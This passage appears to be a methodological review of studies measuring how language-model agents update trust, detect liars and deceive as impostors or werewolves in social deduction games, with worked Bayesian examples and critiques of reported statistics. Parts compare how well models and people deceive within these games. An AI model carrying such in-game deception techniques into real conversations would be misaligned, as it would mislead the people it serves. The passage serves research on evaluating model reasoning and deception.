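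An agent that picked new random scores at every vote would have a volatility of about 0.33, because two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average.

Probability theory also limits how much a rational agent should change its mind. If an agent uses its evidence correctly, it can't predict the direction of its next revision, so its squared changes add up, on average, to the uncertainty it has removed. With a base rate of one third, the initial uncertainty is only 0.222 (1/3 × 2/3). An average change of 0.33 means an average squared change of at least 0.11, so the agent would reach that limit in about two revisions. The vote counts in SocialGrid's league suggest about 14 votes per game. An agent that kept changing its scores by 0.33 throughout such a game would be reacting to noise, whatever the evidence was.

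Volatility also doesn't measure whether changes in trust make an agent more accurate. Lowering trust in an impostor by 0.3 counts the same as lowering trust in a crewmate by 0.3. Researchers can distinguish these changes by checking whether the agent's Brier score improved between votes, or whether the gap between its suspicion of impostors and its suspicion of crewmates widened.

### Before and after a discussion

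Between two votes, an agent may see a body, watch somebody do a task and hear a dozen speeches. Mirakhor isolates the effect of the speeches in AmongUs-X by asking agents questions before and after each discussion. The belief shift for a player is an agent's suspicion of that player after the discussion minus its suspicion before.

Mirakhor summarises all of an agent's shifts as "belief volatility". The calculation rescales the agent's suspicion scores from before and after the discussion so that each set adds up to 1, then takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. This measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Rescaling removes any change that multiplies every score by the same factor. An agent that suspected every player at 0.2 before the discussion and at 0.8 afterwards would have a belief volatility of zero, though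 it had become far more suspicious.

The AmongUs-X data don't establish whether good detectors revise their beliefs more or less than bad ones. According to Mirakhor, stronger detectors revise more decisively after discussion, but the published correlations don't support this. Across the 21 models in self-play, detection skill has a correlation of +0.35 with belief *stability*, so the better detectors changed their minds slightly less. A correlation of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. GPT-5.4 Mini has the most stable beliefs and is among the better detectors, while Llama 3.1 8B has the least stable and is among the worst. In cross-play, the models' average volatility ranges from 0.028 to 0.164, and crewmates' win-based ratings have a correlation of −0.23 with volatility and a rank correlation of +0.05. The case against treating low volatility as a virtue therefore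 rests on examples like the perfect detective.

AmongUs-X samples the models' replies at random, so some of the measured change comes from sampling rather than revision. Asking the same question twice with no discussion in between would show how much volatility sampling alone produces.

Mirakhor does measure direction. One measure is whether a group's voting intentions moved towards or away from the real impostors. Another, which matters for ranking models, is whether an impostor lowered the crewmates' suspicion of itself.

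### Inferring change from votes

Researchers can also measure change without asking agents for numbers. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran ten games with each of three models, with seven crewmates and three impostors per game, and counted how often agents changed their votes from one round to the next. DeepSeek-V3 agents switched 97% of the time, GPT-4o agents 90% and GPT-4o-mini agents 84%. The paper also reports "trust network stability", which is 3%, 10% and 16% for the same models. Each model's two figures add up to 100%, so the two measures appear to contain the same information.

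Most of this switching may have nothing to do with trust. Every vote removes a player, with ties broken at random, so everyone who voted for the ejected player has to choose a new target. More agents therefore have to switch when more of them agree. A fairer count would include only voters whose previous target was still in the game. Switching is also a poor measure of whether votes improve. GPT-4o crewmates voted for an impostor only 10% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 crewmates 56%, but the two models' agents had switching rates seven points apart.

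### Rating every statement

*WOLF* tracks suspicion much more closely, from one statement to the next. Its games have four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that label, and which kind of deception it used (omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication). The listeners make the same judgments about the speaker, and each adds a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

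Agarwal and colleagues then smooth each listener's scores for each speaker over time:

new suspicion = 0.7 × score for the latest statement + 0.3 × previous suspicion

The second term is meant to prevent overreaction, so that distrust settles only after a repeated pattern. With these weights, though, suspicion depends mostly on the latest statement, which counts for 70%. The one before it counts for 21% and everything earlier for 9%. Suppose a listener starts at 0.50 and then catches the speaker in an obvious lie, which it scores as 1. Its smoothed suspicion rises to 0.85. If it scores the speaker's next two statements at 0.30, its suspicion falls to 0.47 and then to 0.35, below where it started. A person who had caught a werewolf lying would not forget it after two harmless remarks. The formula is better suited to tracking how honest a player has sounded lately than which side they are on.

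The detection results compare listeners' judgments with the speakers' labels. The published totals don't match the counts in the same row of the table, so both are shown below. Precision is again the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of deceptive statements that listeners flagged.

| Measure | Published total | Calculated from the counts | Flagging every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
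| Accuracy | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| Precision | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Recall | 48% | 57% | 100% |

The listeners' precision was above 70%, but flagging statements at random would have done about as well, because speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements as deceptive. Listeners discriminated only weakly, flagging 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones. The areas under the ROC curves, where 0.5 means no discrimination, are between 0.55 and 0.58.

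The labels are a bigger problem. Villagers, who have little to hide, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, and werewolves marked 76%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often counted hedging or caution as omission, so a listener who trusted a cautious villager would be marked wrong. In the abstract, they put the werewolves' rate at 31% of turns, without explaining the difference. The results by type of deception are also odd. Listeners flagged 51% of honest statements but only 40% of outright fabrications, of which there were just 28, although Agarwal and colleagues write that fabrications were easier to catch.

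Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% in the last, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed between 44% and 46%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that longer interaction makes liars easier to tell apart. If so, this would be the study's best sign that agents accumulate evidence. But games averaged only 2.6 voting rounds, and suspicion rose by 1.6 points per round, so the last rounds must come from a few unusually long games. Following the same listeners and speakers from round to round would show whether suspicion really grew. Another table in the paper shows that, at the end of the game, villagers on average suspected their most useful allies, the seer (54%) and the doctor (52%), more than the werewolves (46%).

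The amount of data is also uncertain. The workshop abstract by Agarwal and colleagues reports 7,230 statements, while the full paper reports both 7,320 and 324. At 32.4 analysed statements per game, 100 games would produce 3,240 statements and ten games would produce 324. The win shares (70%, 10% and 20%) are also all multiples of ten, so the detailed results may describe ten games.

### How an accusation moves a listener

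Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, avoid some of these difficulties by giving every model the same messages. They first had a mixed group of seven open-weight models play 200 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then searched the daytime discussions for messages in which one player suspected another ("might be a wolf") or directly accused them ("is a wolf"), and found 1,224. Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 of these, and Claude's labels matched their consensus on 144.

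For each message, the software randomly picks one or two surviving players on the villagers' side and reconstructs what each knew at that point. The model under test reads this history and rates the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It then reads the accusation and its own earlier ratings, and reports how far its belief about each player has shifted, again from −3 to +3. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. They also ran a smaller test on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

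Before the accusation, the models could already tell werewolves from villagers to some extent. Models with at most 4 billion parameters rated real werewolves 0.80 points higher than real villagers. The gap was about 1.3 points for models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 points for closed models.

The next table shows how much the accusation then changed listeners' suspicion of the target. "Trusted" accusers are those the listener had rated −3 or −2, and "distrusted" accusers are those the listener had rated +2 or +3.

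| Accuser | All 40 open configurations | Open, at least 30 billion parameters | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, direct accusation | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.52 |
| Werewolf, direct accusation | +0.74 | +0.66 | −0.13 |
| Trusted villager | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.63 |
| Trusted werewolf | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Distrusted villager | +0.33 | +0.10 | −0.46 |
| Distrusted werewolf | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

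"Villager" here means anyone on the villagers' side. Softer statements of suspicion had about half the effect of direct accusations. They raised suspicion of the target by 0.49 when a villager made them and by 0.30 when a werewolf did.

The open models also became less suspicious of the accuser. After a direct accusation, their suspicion fell by 0.51 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.34 if it was a werewolf. Accusing someone made a werewolf look more innocent to the smallest open models, whose suspicion fell by 0.47. The fall was 0.08 in the largest open models, and the closed models' suspicion of werewolf accusers rose by 0.50.

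Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from players they trust without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or lying. The nearly equal shifts for trusted villagers and trusted werewolves, 0.94 and 0.96, are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a listener doesn't know which of its trusted accusers are werewolves. If two accusers look equally innocent and say similar things, even a perfect reasoner has to respond to both in the same way. The similar shifts show that the models found no useful clue in the accusations, but there may have been none to find. The same limit applies when comparing trusted villagers' correct and incorrect accusations, which moved suspicion by 0.94 and 0.96 respectively.

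The results for distrusted accusers are more informative about reasoning, because here the models can use something they already believe. The smallest open models still moved 0.30 points towards a distrusted werewolf's claim. The largest moved 0.12 points away from it, with a 95% margin of error of 0.04. In the rare cases where a werewolf sacrificed its partner with a true accusation, this resistance moved the largest open models 0.29 points in the wrong direction.

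### Anchoring and the scale

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the model its own earlier rating may anchor its answer, keeping the new rating close to the old one. They chose this design because asking for a fresh rating after the message might lead the model to reassess the whole game, and the difference between the two ratings would then include more than the effect of the accusation. They have not compared the two methods.

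The question may also push answers in the other direction, because a model asked how far a message shifted its belief may infer that the message should have shifted it. Replacing the accusation with an irrelevant remark in some trials would reveal this, since any average shift after such a remark must come from the procedure. Zero was still the most common shift, making up 33% of the smallest models' answers and 42% of the largest models'. An average of 0.98 therefore combines many zeros with some large shifts.

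This scale can show whether a model moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved too far, because its ratings don't correspond to defined probabilities. A move from 0 to +1 may also mean more or less than a move from +2 to +3.

### What the right update would be

To judge the direction of a change in trust, we need to know what a rational listener would do. Suppose a villager in a seven-player game knows only that two of the other six players are wolves, and then hears Ann accuse Ben. Before the accusation, Ann and Ben each had a one in three chance of being a wolf. To update those chances, the listener needs to know how likely the accusation would be under each combination of roles Ann and Ben could have.

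Suppose that, in a given discussion, a villager accuses any particular wolf with probability 0.30 and any particular villager with probability 0.15, so villagers are somewhat better than chance at picking wolves. Suppose a wolf accuses its teammate with probability 0.05 and any particular villager with probability 0.30. Players may accuse more than one person.

| Ann | Ben | Probability before | Probability of the accusation | Product |
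|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | wolf | 1/15 | 0.05 | 0.0033 |
| wolf | villager | 4/15 | 0.30 | 0.0800 |
| villager | wolf | 4/15 | 0.30 | 0.0800 |
| villager | villager | 6/15 | 0.15 | 0.0600 |

The products add up to 0.2233. Under Bayes' rule, each case's new probability is its product divided by that total. Ann is a wolf in the first two cases, so the probability that she is one becomes 0.0833 ÷ 0.2233, or 0.373. Ben is a wolf in the first and third cases, which gives the same result. Suspicion of each player rises from 0.333 to 0.373.

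The models in the accusation study changed their trust in the target in the direction these assumptions imply, but they also came to trust the accuser more. Under these assumptions that increase is a mistake, because wolves make more accusations than villagers do, so an accusation is weak evidence that the accuser is a wolf.

The answer depends on the assumed likelihoods. If wolves accuse a particular villager with probability 0.15 instead of 0.30, perhaps because they prefer to stay quiet, the probability that Ann is a wolf falls to 0.236 and the probability that Ben is one rises to 0.455. That matches the models' behaviour. With the other numbers unchanged, suspicion of an accuser should rise if wolves accuse each villager with probability above 0.25 and fall if the probability is lower.

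The released game logs record every accusation and every role, so they could show which case applies. Comparing the published average shifts for true accusations, false accusations and both together implies that roughly half to three quarters of the villagers' accusations named a wolf, and about a tenth of the wolves' did. The example is fairly realistic in this respect, with shares of 57% and 4%. The averages don't show how many accusations each side made, which determines whether making an accusation should make a player look innocent.

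The same method shows how much prior trust should matter. The next table keeps the original likelihoods but varies the listener's initial suspicion of Ann. Initial suspicion of Ben also differs in each row because there are exactly two wolves, so the more likely Ann is to be one, the less likely Ben is.

| Suspicion of Ann before | Suspicion of Ann after | Suspicion of Ben before | Suspicion of Ben after |
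|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

A listener should become more suspicious of an accused player if it trusts the accuser, and less suspicious if it thinks the accuser is probably a werewolf. The closed models show this pattern, with shifts of +0.81 for trusted werewolves and −0.62 for distrusted ones. A listener misled by a trusted werewolf may therefore have reasoned correctly about the accusation but made an earlier error in deciding to trust that player. The smallest models do reason incorrectly about the accusation, because they become more suspicious of the target even when they believe the accuser is a werewolf.

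### Do votes follow beliefs?

Even when an agent revises its beliefs well, they help the crewmates only if they affect its votes. The obvious test is to count how often the agent votes for the player it suspects most. AmongUs-X and SocialGrid collect the data needed for this.

A mismatch between belief and vote can be reasonable. If a crewmate suspects Ann at 0.50 and Ben at 0.45, and three other players have said they will vote for Ben, voting for Ben is the better way to eject a likely impostor. Even when belief and vote match, the belief may not have caused the vote, especially in SocialGrid, where the vote comes first.

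Gao and colleagues studied the link with their program for tracking role probabilities, which keeps a belief record outside the model. After every claim, vote or death, it converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, and adds:

change = weight of the evidence × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

At the start of Gao and colleagues' nine-player game, a villager's suspicion of each other player is 0.375. If an accusation from a fully credible player adds 0.5 to the log-odds, suspicion of the target rises to 0.50. The same accusation from a player with half the credibility adds 0.25, and suspicion rises only to 0.44. The researchers set the weights by hand and don't claim the results are proper Bayesian probabilities. If credibility can't go below zero, an accusation from a probable werewolf can't lower suspicion of the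 target, as it should for the listener in the last example.

The program can show an agent a summary of the record, such as its top suspects, with a note that the summary is subjective. Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games with one DeepSeek model under eight conditions. The table below covers five of those conditions, and its last column shows how often an agent's action matched the record's top suspect.

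| Who saw the record | Games | Wins for the villagers' side | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 200 | 20.5% | not reported |
| both sides | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| villagers' side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| both sides, with many games running at once | 100 | 30.0% | 28.4% |

Of the 200 matched pairs of games in the first two rows, the villagers' side won 58 only with the record and 21 only without it, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

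Agents' actions matched the record only about 21% of the time, which is weak support for the natural explanation that the villagers used it to decide whom to vote for. But this figure understates the villagers' agreement with the record because it includes the werewolves, who have good reason not to attack the top suspect, often their partner. When only the villagers' side saw the record, the match was 37%, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice among eight players. The villagers' side therefore did tend to agree with the record, but they may have reached the same suspects by listening to the same speeches. The program can also keep the record without showing it to any agent, and measuring how often their actions still match it would provide the missing baseline.

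An exact match is also a narrow test, because an agent might instead use the record to rule out two players, speak more cautiously or hold back a risky action. The clearest example of holding back is the witch's poison, which can kill one player during the game. With no record, witches used it in 29 of 200 games and killed somebody on their own side 22 times. When both sides saw the record, witches used it in 11 games and made that mistake 4 times. Both groups killed seven werewolves, so the improvement came entirely from holding back. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had saved a game, that would account for only about half of the 37 extra wins.

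Instructing agents more forcefully to follow the record didn't help. In 80 pairs of games, the match between votes and the record rose from 25% to 28%, while the win rate for the villagers' side fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a drop well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the record often had no clear favourite. If the top three suspects have probabilities of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39, telling the agent to vote for the first makes it act certain without giving it better information.

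### Why the audit claims no cause

Gao and colleagues say that the rise in wins is associated with the condition as a whole and leave its mechanism open. Besides the low match, their main reason comes from games in which only one side could read the record. If the record worked by helping its readers find werewolves, it should have helped the villagers' side most when only that side could read it. But the villagers' side won 25.3% of those games, compared with 31.3% of the games in which only the werewolves could read it.

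The order of those two figures is uncertain, because each condition had 150 games and the six-point difference between them has a margin of error of about ten points. The increase from 20.5% to 25.3% could also be chance. Werewolves seem to have lost more often when only they saw the record than when nobody saw it, by 10.8 points with a margin of about nine. This is harder to explain, because werewolves already know who their partners are and so learn little from a list of likely werewolves. The extra text may have distracted them or changed how they spoke, but the experiment can't show which. Repeating a condition can also change the result considerably. When both sides saw the record, the batch with many games running at once produced 30.0% wins instead of 39.0%, although neither batch had any recorded model errors.

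The comparison with no record is also flawed. Gao and colleagues removed the record's content from the prompt but kept the instructions and structure built around it. An agent told to use a belief summary that is missing may play worse than one given no such instructions. Part of the gain from 20.5% to 39.0% could therefore come from the leftover instructions lowering the baseline.

They propose two further conditions to separate these explanations. In one, agents would get a prompt written without any reference to a belief record. If they still won about 39% of games on the villagers' side, the record would have added nothing. In the other, agents would get a record in the usual format with the probabilities shuffled among the players. If the villagers' side won as often with the shuffled record as with the real one, the benefit would have to come from the presence of the text rather than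 the probabilities it gives for each player.

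## Comparing agents with rule-based players, probabilistic solvers and people

Random voting gives researchers only a lower baseline for judging agents' votes. Crewmates who vote for impostors no more often than chance may be reasoning badly, or they may have seen no evidence that would let anyone identify an impostor. Either could explain the near-chance voting in SocialGrid. To tell which, researchers need to know how well an ideal player would have done with the same evidence.

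### The best accuracy the evidence allows

Suppose a game has one impostor and somebody has just died, leaving Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. Ann and Ben were together in another room at the time, while Cara and Dev were each alone. Dev is the impostor. The table shows the probability two of the crewmates should each assign to every player being the impostor, if nothing else distinguishes the suspects.

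| Suspect | Ann's view | Cara's view before anyone speaks | Cara's view after Ann and Ben speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cara | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Ann knows her own role and saw Ben, so she can rule out two of the four possible role assignments. Ben can rule out the same two. Cara can rule out only herself until Ann and Ben confirm each other's alibi. Because there is only one impostor, at least one of them must be a crewmate, and an honest crewmate with a good memory would not confirm a false alibi, so Cara can then be certain that Dev is the impostor. If there were two impostors, Ann and Ben might have invented the alibi together.

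The best expected accuracy is the probability that each voter's most likely suspect is guilty, averaged over the voters. Without talk, it is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 44%. With talk, it is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 3, or 67%, because Ann and Ben still can't choose between Cara and Dev, who accuse each other. The chance level is 33% in both cases.

Suppose agents score 40%, which is 7 percentage points above chance. That is a good result in the silent game, where the most they could gain is 11 points. In the game with talk they could gain 33, so they have missed most of what they could have worked out. The same method gives a limit for trust scores. Ann's ideal suspicions of the other three players are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which give an expected Brier score of 0.167, compared with 0.222 for always stating the base rate.

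When the evidence settles a player's role, a wrong answer shows a failure of reasoning. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example based on Avalon, with five players, two of them evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails its quest, and so does a team of Carol and Dave. Each team must contain an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this, and in the answer the researchers quote, every player has a probability of 0.5.

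### How a solver infers roles

Xu, Meng and colleagues automate this kind of elimination in *CSP4SDG* (2025), a solver for Avalon and Mafia that needs no training. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first converts the game log into four kinds of constraints:

- Evidence fixes a player's role, for example when the game reveals that a night victim was a bystander.
- A phenomenon limits the possible roles. If a quest receives one fail card, at least one member of the team is evil.
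- An assertion is an outright claim, such as "I am Percival" (a good player with some private information about who Merlin is).
- A hypothesis is a weaker signal, such as a mild suspicion or a vote against a team.

The solver lists every possible assignment of roles and removes those that contradict the evidence or phenomena. It then scores each remaining assignment:

score = product of the weights of assertions that fit × (1 + sum of the weights of hypotheses that fit)

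The solver divides each assignment's score by the sum of all the scores to get that assignment's probability. To find the probability that Dev is the impostor, it adds up the probabilities of all the assignments in which he is the impostor.

In the example above, Ann has two role assignments left, and each starts with a score of 1. If Cara says Dev seems suspicious, and this hypothesis has a weight of 0.2, the assignment with Dev as the impostor scores 1.2. The probability that he is the impostor rises from 50% to 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%. An alternative setting weights each hypothesis by its information gain, or how much it would reduce uncertainty about the roles.

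Outright claims have far more influence because *CSP4SDG* gives them a weight of 10,000. If Dev were the first to say "Cara is evil", the solver would calculate a 99.99% probability that she is. That would return to 50% only when Cara accused him too. The formula doesn't include the chance that the speaker is lying, which an ideal player would consider.

The highest possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as the solver's. If the solver does better than an agent with the same information, the agent has left some evidence unused. If both perform at chance, a better solver might still find useful evidence.

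### What the solver achieved

Xu, Meng and colleagues used three sets of human games: 21 six-player games of Avalon with chat, 44 games of Mafia with four to ten players, and 12,699 games of Avalon without chat. They ran the solver from several viewpoints, including those of an outside observer and each role. The table shows the average probability given to players' true roles, with all hypotheses included and weighted by information gain. The model in the games with chat is GPT-4o-mini.

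| Games and viewpoint | Random guessing, as published | Model alone | Solver | Model shown the solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon with chat, observer | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Avalon with chat, ordinary good player | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Avalon with chat, Merlin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Mafia, observer | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Six-player Avalon without chat, observer | not given | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

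The solver beats the model in every row, but some of the gaps are weak evidence about inference. Merlin knows which two players are evil, and the published random baseline of 0.40 does not account for this. Including that knowledge raises the baseline to 0.61, so the solver's 0.65 is only slightly better than guessing.

The figure of 0.60 for an ordinary good player is also surprisingly high, because that player knows only its own role beyond what the observer knows. The corresponding figure in the six-player games without chat is 0.42. If the program also revealed the other ordinary good player, that would explain the difference, since random guessing would then score 0.50.

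The model's scores are suspiciously low. An ordinary good player who knew only its own role would score 0.17 by getting one of six players right, but the model scored 0.13, so it apparently either didn't receive its role or didn't use it. It also scored 0.12 when its prompt contained the solver's answer, although copying that answer would have given it 0.60. This is a serious failure, but it may be a failure to use the prompt rather than to work out who is lying.

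In Mafia, the solver's best result comes from its simplest setting, which ignores everything players say, but this result is probably inflated. The solver's most probable assignment gets 90% of roles right in this setting, compared with 76% when it uses hypotheses. Without hypotheses or assertions, all the remaining assignments have the same score, so the program picks one arbitrarily. A random pick would get 70% of roles right on average, and the extra 20 points probably come from the order in which the files list the players. In a ten-player game with two mafiosi, calling everyone a bystander would get 80% of roles right without finding either mafioso.

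Xu, Meng and colleagues got similar results with four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and conclude that language models have a conceptual limitation that greater capacity won't remove. But all five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and none is a specialised reasoning model, so the experiment can't support a prediction about later models. The researchers also call the solver's probabilities calibrated, but they measure only accuracy.

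Rahimirad and colleagues built a solver into an agent, called GRAIL, rather than comparing the two. A neural network trained on over 100,000 human games of Avalon estimates each player's role from teams, votes and quest results. A second component combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil. A language model processes the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. Four GRAIL agents won 75% of their games on average, compared with 71% for four agents running on the full DeepSeek-R1. With 20 games per pairing, these rates are effectively equal. A version of GRAIL that ignored the chat when judging roles and used a model with only 8 billion parameters also won 75%. Much of the evidence needed to win was therefore in the public record of votes and quests.

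### Role guesses in Secret Hitler

In Secret Hitler, a president nominates a chancellor each round and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, they enact a liberal or fascist policy from cards that only they can see. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in place.

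Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested five open-weight models dating from December 2024 to April 2025 in games with three liberals, one fascist and Hitler. The work originated in Bauer's master's thesis, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (2025). Each model played against four programs that use reputation scores to choose moves and a language model to write messages. Their messages may therefore have little connection with how they choose moves.

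After each round, the model privately states every other player's role. Role identification accuracy is the share of these answers that are right, and "Unknown" counts as wrong. The table gives the results when the models played as liberals.

| Model | All roles | Liberals identified | Fascists identified | Hitler identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.4% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9% | 30.1% | 53.0% | 7.1% |
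| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4% | 40.1% | 54.6% | 31.1% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 44.3% | 40.1% | 61.2% | 36.1% |

A liberal faces two other liberals, a fascist and Hitler, so assigning those roles at random would give an accuracy of (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)², or 37.5%. Bauer notes that only the two reasoning models, Qwen 3 and R1 Distill, do better. But a player that always answered "liberal" would score 50%, more than either model, without ever identifying the fascist or Hitler.

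The results for each role are more informative. R1 Distill identified 61% of fascists, compared with 25% for random assignment, but only 40% of liberals, compared with 50%. It may have recognised fascists or called too many players fascists. The share of its "fascist" answers that were correct would show which.

### Agreement with expert votes

Bauer also compared agents with experienced players, using about 1,000 games from a website for competitive play. Each agent took over one round near the end of a human game, chose a chancellor and voted on the government. Bauer then counted how often the agent's vote matched the human player's, using only cases where both had chosen chancellors from the same party.

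| Agent | Votes matching the expert's |
|---|---|
| Rule-based player | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 62.3% |
| Llama 70B | 59.7% |
| Random player | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% |

The abstract attributes the 59.7% to Llama 3.1 70B, but the results table attributes it to Llama 3.3 70B. The table is probably right, because Llama 3.3 70B is the only 70-billion-parameter Llama model the study lists.

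Bauer concludes that language models can't yet outperform rule-based agents in critical decisions, but the rule-based player votes without inferring anybody's role. As a liberal it always votes "Yes", and as a fascist it votes "No" unless the proposed government includes a fascist. People voted "Yes" only 48.5% of the time across all late rounds in the human games, so always voting "Yes" should not match liberal experts nearly as often as it does. The selected rounds must contain an unusually large share of "Yes" votes. A model that was more cautious than the experts would score badly on these rounds even if its suspicions were correct.

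Expert votes can also be wrong. About half of the human games ended when a majority elected Hitler chancellor. In a seven-player game, the most common size in the data, at least one of the four liberals must have voted for the government that defeated them. If the replayed rounds include those final votes, a model that correctly voted "No" would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. The 86.7% therefore measures similarity to the experts and is not an upper limit on detection.

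### Step-by-step prompts and memory

A model might also score low because it needed a better prompt to use the evidence. Bauer tested this with Llama 3.3 70B by asking it to reason before each action, storing its earlier reflections, or adding written advice. The win rates below cover all roles, and the accuracies cover games in which the model was a liberal.

| Added to the prompt | Win rate | Role identification accuracy |
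|---|---|---|
| nothing | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 44.7% | 43.0% |
| memory | 56.5% | 38.8% |
| reasoning and memory | 54.5% | 37.5% |
| reasoning, memory, role advice and a strategy guide | 50.0% | 40.7% |

None of these additions made the model better at identifying roles. The fall in the win rate with step-by-step reasoning is less certain, because with 100 games per condition, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. Bauer ran somewhat more than 100 games, but the fascist role accounts for only a fifth of them, so the 23-point fall in fascist wins that the study highlights is even less certain. Bauer's main test of the same model, which used reasoning and memory by default, had a win rate of 46.0%, 8.5 points below the result for the same combination here.

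In the experiment, these prompts didn't help one model that had no special training in reasoning. Reasoning may still help in the game, since the two models with such training were the best at identifying roles. Those two also differ from the others in additional ways, so a fairer test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model.

### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* compares how agents and people play as impostors. GPT-4o agents played 35 ten-player games of Mafia, each with two mafiosi, and people recruited online played 28 games. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles of ejected players removed, and named two suspects.

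The detector correctly named at least one mafioso less often in the model games than in the human games, partly because the number of players differed (see the discussion of chance levels). It correctly named both mafiosi in 8.1% of readings of model games and 12.6% of readings of human games. The researchers conclude that models deceive better than people.

The reader saw one transcript for each day of a game, and each transcript included everything from the earlier days. The table shows how often the reader named at least one mafioso. The last column is the success rate for guessing at random in a ten-player game, after ruling out night victims, who can't be mafiosi.

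| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Random guess among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 38% |
| day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 42% |
| day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 46% |
| day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 52% |

The order reverses on day 4, although very few games lasted that long. Even on day 2, when every game is still included, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 25 points. *Hidden in Plain Text* reports no significance test, and two groups of equally good liars could easily produce these numbers. The last column also shows that some of the reader's improvement over time could come from having fewer suspects.

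If the difference is real, deception is only one possible cause. The mafiosi may also have been hard to find because the bystanders were poor at looking innocent. The reader has to tell the two apart, so the bystanders' behaviour matters just as much. Ten agents running on GPT-4o may all sound alike, and a bystander who keeps analysing everyone's motives can look as suspicious as a mafioso. In one example, the reader accused an innocent player of subtly steering suspicion towards others.

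Agents also wrote far more than people. They averaged 269 messages per game of about 110 words each, or roughly 29,500 words, while people averaged 73 messages of about six words, or roughly 430 words. The researchers argue that long transcripts didn't overwhelm the reader, because it did better as games went on. But later days also bring votes and deaths, which could improve its results even if it was missing much of the conversation. The human players had less to say and may have put in less effort. The researchers had already excluded 16 of the original 44 games because participants failed to vote or had technical problems.

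All the results depend on GPT-4-Turbo as the only reader of the transcripts. It may be worse at recognising lies by GPT-4o than lies by people, and human readers might show the opposite pattern. A stronger test would place one GPT-4o mafioso among human players and one person among GPT-4o players, then give the transcripts to several models and people. This would separate the liar's skill from the group's behaviour and the reader's weaknesses.

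Rahimirad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in Avalon. GRAIL's beliefs separated good and evil players less confidently when the evil players were people than when they were language models, which the researchers take as a sign that people deceive better. The two studies used different models, and GRAIL relied heavily on votes and team choices, so an evil player's actions mattered as well as its words. The studies don't establish whether people or models are better liars, even for models from 2024 and 2025.

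### How well people detect impostors and lies

Rahimirad and colleagues directly compared how well people and agents detect evil players in the same games, which few studies have done. They put three agents and one person on the good side against two people on the evil side, and did not tell participants that any players were agents. They treated each vote on a proposed team as a prediction of whether the team contained an evil player. GRAIL made better predictions than people did (p = 0.007) and than agents using the reasoning model o4-mini (p = 0.01).

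Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The human players were novices, while GRAIL had learned from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Its advantage suggests that game records contain information novices miss, though experienced players might notice more of it.

Research on lie detection outside games suggests that human performance is a low standard for agents to meet. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo covered about 24,000 people judging whether statements were true. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

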